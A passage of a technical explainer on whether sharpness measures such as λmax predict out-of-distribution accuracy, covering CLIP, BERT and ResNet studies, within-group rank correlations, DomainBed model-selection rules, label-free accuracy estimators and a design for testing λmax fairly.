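Among ResNets, lower values of the closest substitute for λmax correlated weakly with better out-of-distribution accuracy, as expected, but among transformers they correlated fairly strongly with worse accuracy. Larger radii weakened the correlation for transformers but did not reverse it.

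Adaptive scaling did not make sharpness a better predictor. For ResNets, it turned a weak positive correlation into a negative one unless the logits were also normalised. A measure that avoids the rescaling objection can therefore predict worse than one that doesn't.

The ResNet results also hide a pattern. Among ResNets with the same augmentation and mixup settings, flatter networks had clearly lower error on ordinary test images. The pattern broke down when all the settings were combined. Four hypothetical networks show how this can happen:

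| Network | Augmentation | Sharpness | Test error, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | no | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | yes | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | yes | 4 | 6 |

In each pair of networks with the same augmentation, the flatter one has the lower error. But both augmented networks are sharper and more accurate than the other two. The flatter network is therefore more accurate in two of the six possible pairs and less accurate in four, which gives a τ of −0.33.

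On the corrupted images, the ResNet groups overlapped and the trend was even less clear. The transformers had no strong positive correlation even within groups, and some whose sharpness differed tenfold had the same test error.

### Why the flatter CLIP networks did worse

Andriushchenko and colleagues suggest that the learning rate explains the CLIP results. CLIP learned its features from a far larger dataset than ImageNet, and these features work well on sketches, paintings and other shifted data. Fine-tuning changes them only a little at a low learning rate but more at a high one, which can make them less robust.

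A higher learning rate also tends to lead to flatter regions. We would expect this for λmax from the edge of stability, and Andriushchenko and colleagues found the same tendency for adaptive sharpness in their CLIP and CIFAR-10 networks. High learning rates would then produce CLIP networks that are both flatter and less robust, even if flatness itself did no harm.

This could be enough to account for the size of the correlation. Suppose we fine-tune ten networks with a low learning rate and ten with a high one. Suppose also that every low-rate network is sharper and has lower OOD error than every high-rate network, but that sharpness and error are unrelated within each group. All 100 pairs with different learning rates then count towards a negative correlation, and the 90 pairs within groups cancel out on average, so τ is about −100/190, or −0.53. This is close to the values for CLIP on ImageNet-R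 and ImageNet-A.

This explanation is still a hypothesis. The fine-tuning runs used random combinations of settings, so there are no clear groups of runs with the same learning rate in which to check whether the correlation disappears. The hypothesis also cannot explain the negative correlations for BERT, because all of those networks had the same learning rate.

The same reasoning casts doubt on some positive results. A network trained from scratch has no robust features to lose, and a high learning rate often helps it generalise. Sharpness can then appear to predict accuracy only because it reflects the learning rate. Batch size, momentum and weight decay can have a similar effect because they also change the amount of noise in training. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that studies of sharpness commonly vary these settings together, although they all reflect essentially the same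 trend. The Rényi-sharpness experiments described earlier also varied several of these settings, so the same concern applies to them.

These correlations are consistent with the gains from flatness-seeking training on DomainBed. The DomainBed experiments compare training methods, while the correlations are computed across trained networks whose sharpness differs for many reasons.

### A positive result on rotated digits

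Zou and colleagues report the clearest result in favour of flatness. They trained small fully connected networks on Rotated MNIST, holding out one of the six rotation angles each time, and plotted sharpness against accuracy on the held-out angle. Flatter networks had higher accuracy in the main plot, which covers the four middle angles and networks trained with ERM, SWAD, mixup and GroupDRO, with six random seeds each. Further plots with 12 seeds per method, including CORAL, showed the same tendency for each method and each held-out angle.

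Unlike the models in the CLIP comparison, those in the further plots were all trained with the same learning rate, batch size and weight decay, so differences in these settings cannot explain the trend.

The result is narrower than it may first appear, partly because Zou and colleagues used relative flatness, computed for a single layer. As the ridge regression example showed, this quantity can fall while λmax stays the same or rises.

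The shift is also mild. The main plot covers hidden angles of 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees, each between two angles the network saw in training. This is closer to filling a gap in the training data than to moving from photographs to sketches. On such a task, a measure that predicts ordinary test accuracy could easily predict OOD accuracy too.

The number of networks is also small. With 12 unrelated networks, the absolute value of τ has to exceed about 0.45 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Zou and colleagues also rescaled the sharpness values of the different methods to a common scale before plotting them together. This is reasonable because the methods produce features of different sizes, but it removes some of the differences between methods that a general predictor would have to handle. The combined plot is therefore closer to the comparisons within groups of ResNets, where flatness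 was also a good predictor, than to the comparisons across all settings, where it was not.

Zou and colleagues say they computed sharpness on "all domain training sets", which may include images from the hidden angle. If so, the measure depends on information that would not be available in practice.

The BERT experiment also varied only the seed, but the correlations on HANS were mostly negative, including the strongest one. Keeping the training settings fixed therefore does not guarantee that flatter networks will do better.

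### Networks trained on more data

More training data is one of the most dependable ways to improve a network, but Fan, Sandlund and Ko found in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) that it can lead to sharper minima. They compared networks with the same architecture on the same loss surface, some of them trained on additional examples.

They measured flatness by the volume of the region around the weights where the training loss stays low:

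1. Choose a small set of training examples, which defines the loss surface.
2. Pick a random direction and scale the change to the size of each layer's weights.
3. Move from the trained weights in that direction until the loss reaches a threshold, usually 0.1, and record the distance r.
4. Repeat for 500 directions and average rⁿ, where n is the number of weights. The volume is proportional to this average.

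Small differences in distance become huge differences in volume when n is large. With 1,000 weights, increasing every distance by 1% multiplies the volume by about 21,000.

On MNIST, a fully connected network trained on 60 images reached 67.5% test accuracy, and one trained on all 60,000 reached 97.7%. On the loss surface defined by the 60 images, the more accurate network had a much smaller volume and was also sharper by most other summaries of the distances, including the average and the shortest. Fan and colleagues found the same ordering on CIFAR-10.

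Their explanation is that many settings of the weights have a low loss on a small dataset, and training tends to find the settings that occupy the most volume. The better solutions also have a low loss, but they occupy too little volume for training to find them. Adding data raises the loss in the large regions and leaves the better solutions as the largest ones that remain.

However, sharpness did not make these networks generalise well. When Fan and colleagues added wrongly labelled examples to the training data, the minima were also sharper on the original data but generalised badly, so the sharp minima included both the best and the worst solutions. With the amount of data held fixed, SAM and smaller batches both led to flatter minima (larger volumes) and better test accuracy. Whether flatness goes with accuracy therefore depends on what was varied between the networks.

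Sharpness can also increase while test accuracy improves within a single training run. Fan and colleagues extended training from 500 to 5,000 epochs on a task based on arithmetic modulo 97. The training loss hardly changed and test accuracy rose greatly, but the volume shrank steadily.

The starting loss may explain part of the difference between the MNIST networks. A network trained only on the 60 images can fit them more closely than one that must also fit thousands of others, so it may start further below the threshold. If the loss is quadratic and two networks have the same curvature, one that starts at a loss of 0.05 reaches a threshold of 0.1 after 29% less distance than one that starts at zero. Fan and colleagues found similar results with other thresholds, so the starting loss is less likely to be the whole explanation.

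Volume is also a poor substitute for λmax. Random directions in a large network are nearly perpendicular to the top eigenvector, so the distances measured along them depend mostly on the other eigenvalues.

All of these experiments used test data from the same source as the training data. To extend the idea to unseen domains, we could train one network on photographs alone and another on photographs, paintings and cartoons, then measure the sharpness of both on the photographs. If the same reasoning holds, the second network should be sharper on the photographs but more accurate on sketches. Fan and colleagues did not test this.

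## How can the eigenvalue be tested as a predictor on one's own models?

To test λmax fairly, we need many networks that differ in a few known ways, a single loss on which to compute λmax for all of them, and a domain not used in training or tuning. We can then check whether λmax ranks the networks by their accuracy on that domain, and whether it does so better than measures that take less compute.

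### Training and measuring the networks

1. Fix the architecture, training data, augmentation, batch size and base optimiser.
2. Hide one domain and train on the others with ERM, SAM, IRM and V-REx. Use every combination of three learning rates and three random seeds, with three values for SAM's radius and for each penalty weight. This gives nine ERM networks and 27 of each other kind, or 90 in all.
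3. Stop each run when the pooled training loss, without any penalty, reaches a common value. Record the runs that never reach it.
4. Choose a set of training images, with equal numbers from each training domain. On these images, measure λmax, the trace and adaptive sharpness of the pooled loss for every network, with augmentation off and the network in evaluation mode.
5. Only then measure accuracy on the hidden domain.
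6. Repeat with each of the other domains hidden. A dataset with four domains needs 360 networks.

The base optimiser can reverse the relationship between sharpness and generalisation. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) compares three optimisers on the language model GPT-2 and reports a strong negative correlation between sharpness and the generalisation gap under one of them, AdamW. A full grid of settings is better than random combinations because it contains many pairs of networks that differ in only one setting.

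Several seeds are necessary because chance differences between runs can be as large as the effects of interest. Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, retrained the same configurations with different seeds and found that the typical standard deviation of accuracy on the hidden domain was 2.3 percentage points on TerraIncognita and 1.2 on SVIRO, a dataset of car interiors.

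If the shared training loss is set too low, it can exclude the networks that generalise best. On Colored MNIST, a network that uses only colour can reach a pooled cross-entropy of 0.42, but one that uses only shape cannot go below 0.56 without memorising images. A shared loss of 0.5 would therefore exclude the shape network. It is safer to choose a loss that all four methods can reach, or to compare the methods separately.

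Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, also stopped training at a common loss and discarded the networks that did not reach it. This removed 208 of the 540 language models in one group. Discarding that many models can change a correlation, so a study should report which settings the discarded models used.

### Rank correlation within groups

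Kendall's τ, which compares how λmax and OOD error order each pair of networks, can be very different within groups of similar networks and overall. Suppose we train three networks with a low learning rate and three with a high one, using the same three seeds:

| Seed | λmax, low rate | OOD error, low rate | λmax, high rate | OOD error, high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 30% | 10 | 40% |
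| 2 | 50 | 32% | 15 | 42% |
| 3 | 60 | 34% | 20 | 44% |

Within each group, the flatter network has the lower error in all three pairs, so τ is +1. Between the groups, the flatter network has the higher error in all nine pairs. Over all 15 pairs, τ is (6 − 9)/15 = −0.2.

The relevant figure depends on the decision. If we have already settled on the low learning rate, choosing the flattest network gives the best result, an error of 30%. If we choose the flattest of all six, the error is 40%. Ranking by λmax puts every pair of networks from the same group in the right order and every pair from different groups in the wrong order. The overall τ of −0.2 combines these two results, which is why it suggests only a weak relationship.

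*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) identifies this pattern as Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. It recommends caution when comparing the sharpness of networks with different architectures or training settings.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019) introduced the granulated Kendall's coefficient to stop a shared training setting from inflating τ. For each setting, we compute τ among networks that differ only in that setting, then average τ over all such groups. The final score is the average of these values over the settings.

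*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) gives an example with two values each for the learning rate, batch size and optimiser. To score the learning rate, we hold the batch size at 64 and the optimiser at SGD and compare the two networks that differ only in learning rate. We repeat this for the other three combinations of batch size and optimiser and average the four results.

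In the six-network example, the coefficient is +1 for the seed and −1 for the learning rate, so the separate coefficients are more informative than their average of zero. Real groups should be larger, since three networks in random order give a τ of +1 one time in six.

### DomainBed's model-selection rules

In practice we usually have to choose one network. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz consider a training method incomplete without a rule for doing this, and DomainBed offers three:

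| Rule | Procedure | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | Hold back 20% of each training domain, pool these images and choose the network with the highest accuracy on them | Training and test data have similar distributions |
| Leave-one-domain-out | For each combination of settings, train once without each training domain and average the accuracies on the omitted domains; retrain the best combination on all of them | Training and test domains come from one larger population of domains |
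| Test-domain validation ("oracle") | Choose the network with the highest accuracy on held-back images from the hidden domain | Labelled images from the hidden domain are available |

The oracle rule is unsuitable for this test because it selects models using the out-of-distribution accuracy that λmax is supposed to predict. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limit it to 20 queries per method, one for each combination of settings, and allow no early stopping.

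*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) follows the stricter practice of using training-domain validation and keeping all data from the held-out domain out of training, tuning and selection. In a test of λmax, tuning includes choosing the stopping loss and the radius used to measure sharpness.

The name of a selection rule can be misleading. Song and colleagues call theirs "leave-one-out cross-validation", but they use DomainBed's first rule, choosing the network by its accuracy on validation images from the domains it trained on.

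Leave-one-domain-out seems the natural choice because it imitates a change of domain, but it does not clearly select better networks. Zaveri trained 64 configurations for each choice of hidden domain on VLCS and OfficeHome. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between each validation score and accuracy on the hidden domain:

| Validation score | VLCS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 0.81 | 0.94 |
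| Leave-one-domain-out | 0.67 | 0.98 |

The configuration chosen by training-domain validation was on average 0.9 points less accurate than the best of the 64, and the one chosen by leave-one-domain-out was 2.1 points less accurate. One possible reason for the larger gap is that leave-one-domain-out scores networks trained on one fewer domain than the final network (two instead of three on these datasets).

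Zaveri then used these results to design a combined rule. It shortlists the 16 configurations with the best training-domain validation accuracy and picks the one with the highest leave-one-domain-out average minus the standard deviation across domains. He fixed the rule before testing it on TerraIncognita and SVIRO. It gained 0.1 points over training-domain validation alone, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 1.0, and did worse on nine of the 14 hidden domains.

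### Does λmax add to validation accuracy?

Training-domain validation accuracy is the right baseline for λmax, because it takes one pass over the held-back images and already predicts OOD accuracy fairly well. If λmax correlates with OOD accuracy only because both correlate with validation accuracy, there is no reason to compute it.

We can test this by fitting a formula of the kind that Vedantam and colleagues used:

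predicted OOD error = a × validation error + b × log λmax + c

If we fit the formula's parameters a, b and c separately for each hidden domain, we use labels from that domain, which nobody has in practice. A stricter test is to fit them on some hidden domains and predict the errors on another. λmax is useful if these predictions are more accurate than those from validation error alone.

*Robustness to Pruning Predicts Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) describes a related check, a conditional-independence test. It estimates how much a measure helps predict the generalisation gap once the training settings are known. If λmax only reflects the learning rate, the estimate should be close to zero.

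Zaveri's two-stage design suggests a more practical test, in which you shortlist the 16 networks with the best validation accuracy, then compare the one with the lowest λmax with the one with the best validation accuracy. The shortlist matters because a high correlation across all networks can come mostly from identifying the bad ones, while in practice you have to choose between several good ones.

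### Predictors that use unlabelled target data

If we have unlabelled images from the new domain, we can compare λmax with stronger predictors. The simplest is average confidence, the mean probability that the network assigns to its predicted class. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) corrects this estimate using validation images. If the validation error is 10%, we find the confidence level that 10% of the validation images fall below. If 25% of the new images fall below that level, the estimated error is 25%.

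Confidence optimal transport (COT) measures how far the predicted probabilities on the new images are from the mix of labels in the training data, and COTT adds a threshold. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes FRAP, which uses a general image model such as CLIP alongside the network. It adjusts CLIP's confidence to match the network's, averages the two models' predictions with more weight on the more confident model, and measures how well the network agrees with the average.

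Li and colleagues compared these methods on 18 test settings, including corrupted images and newly collected photographs. The table gives the average absolute difference between estimated and true error, in percentage points:

| Method | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.3 |
| ATC | 8.5 |
| COT | 7.7 |
| COTT | 6.7 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.5 |

FRAP's narrow lead over COTT depends on the choice of datasets, since COTT was closer in ten of the 18 settings. CLIP explains only part of FRAP's performance. When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP's predictions with random ones, the average difference was 8.1 points, still slightly smaller than ATC's.

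Averages also hide large failures. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), ATC's average difference ranges from about 3 points under one shift to about 36 under another.

An estimator can be wrong about every network's accuracy and still rank the networks correctly, so we should also compare τ. Ng and colleagues did this for neighbourhood invariance, which they call local manifold smoothness. They make ten altered copies of each test image or sentence and record the share that the network assigns to the most commonly predicted class. If eight copies get the same class, the score for that image or sentence is 0.8. They average these scores over the test set.

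On image classification, neighbourhood invariance had a τ of 0.75 with OOD accuracy, compared with 0.54 for ATC. The 0.75 came from altering images with a standard mix of changes in colour, contrast and geometry. Erasing random patches instead gave only 0.21.

Neighbourhood invariance also declined less than ATC under one larger shift. For language models trained on Amazon reviews, its τ was 0.83 on other Amazon categories and 0.82 on drug reviews, while ATC's fell from about 0.71 to between 0.36 and 0.44. But for small convolutional networks tested on clinical notes, τ was only 0.08 for neighbourhood invariance and about −0.11 for ATC. Ng and colleagues added wrong labels to some training sets to widen the range of accuracy, which probably made the language models easier to rank than a set of well-trained networks would be.

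None of these methods can detect every failure. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) explains that average confidence and ATC need the relation between input and label to stay the same, and that unlabelled data alone generally do not determine accuracy. For example, the colour classifier on Colored MNIST has 85% confidence on every image, including those in the test domain, where its accuracy is 10%. Rotating a digit does not change its colour, so the classifier's neighbourhood invariance under rotation would be perfect and would not reveal the failure either.

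For a fair comparison, we should group methods by the data they need. If λmax is computed on training images, we should compare it with validation accuracy. If we also allow unlabelled target images, we should compare it with ATC, COTT, FRAP and neighbourhood invariance. Vedantam and colleagues computed such measures on one half of the hidden domain and measured error on the other.

### How the test goes wrong

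- Measuring penalised objectives. λmax then tends to rise with the penalty weight, and the IRM and V-REx networks may look sharp as a group. Recomputing λmax on the pooled loss changes the ranking.
- Differing confidence. λmax closely follows the networks' average confidence, and τ changes a lot, or even changes sign, when we normalise the logits. Networks stopped at the same loss can still differ in this way.
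- Too few domains. τ changes sign when we leave out one hidden domain. More seeds do not solve this, because they show how much training varies on the same domains. Even if λmax were irrelevant, four independent hidden domains would all give a τ of the same sign one time in eight.
- Choosing the sharpness measure after seeing the results. The chosen measure does well on the original networks and worse on new ones. If we try 20 unrelated, useless measures, the chance that at least one passes a 5% significance test is 64%.
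- Relying on one training recipe. A small change, such as a different momentum value, reverses the trend although accuracy hardly changes. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, found such reversals in several widely used measures and recommend checking for them explicitly.

The perturbation radius is easy to overlook, but Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, 2026) found that it substantially affects how well sharpness explains generalisation. Trying ten radii and reporting only the best is therefore much like doing the same with ten different measures.

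The remedy is to choose the measure, radius, groups and main comparison before looking at the held-out domain, and then test that choice on a new dataset. Luo, Long and colleagues (2026; not the group behind Eigen-SAM) did something similar in *TuneAhead*, which predicts the results of fine-tuning language models. They reduced more than 50 candidate features to 24, including a measure of flatness, before using their test data.

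### Which results would support which claim

A positive overall τ, with positive values in most groups and on most hidden domains, would support the claim that λmax correlates with OOD error. To be useful in practice, λmax would also have to predict OOD error better than validation accuracy does. The worst group matters as much as the average, because a good average can hide settings in which a measure fails. For this reason, *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) evaluates measures by their largest error over a family of experimental settings.

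The claim that the flattest networks are guaranteed to do well needs a different analysis. Before the test, we should define "flattest", for instance as the lowest tenth by λmax, and set a maximum acceptable OOD error. In the 90-network design, nine networks would qualify for each hidden domain. A single clear failure would refute the guarantee. Even if the nine networks were independent, nine successes would support it only weakly, because the true failure rate could still be up to 28% at 95% confidence.

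Testing the causal claim requires lowering λmax in several ways while changing as little else as possible. One convenient way is to change SAM's radius. *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026) examines how the radius relates to λmax at a fixed learning rate and batch size, and reports results consistent with its theory that a larger radius lowers the upper limit on λmax. It also relates accuracy to a combination of radius, learning rate and batch size, but notes that this shows only their joint association with accuracy.

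Suppose a larger SAM radius and a higher learning rate each reduce λmax from 100 to 50. If lower curvature itself helps, OOD error should fall by about the same amount in both cases, and smaller reductions in λmax should give smaller gains. If error falls from 35% to 32% with the larger SAM radius but rises to 37% with the higher learning rate, λmax alone cannot explain the results.
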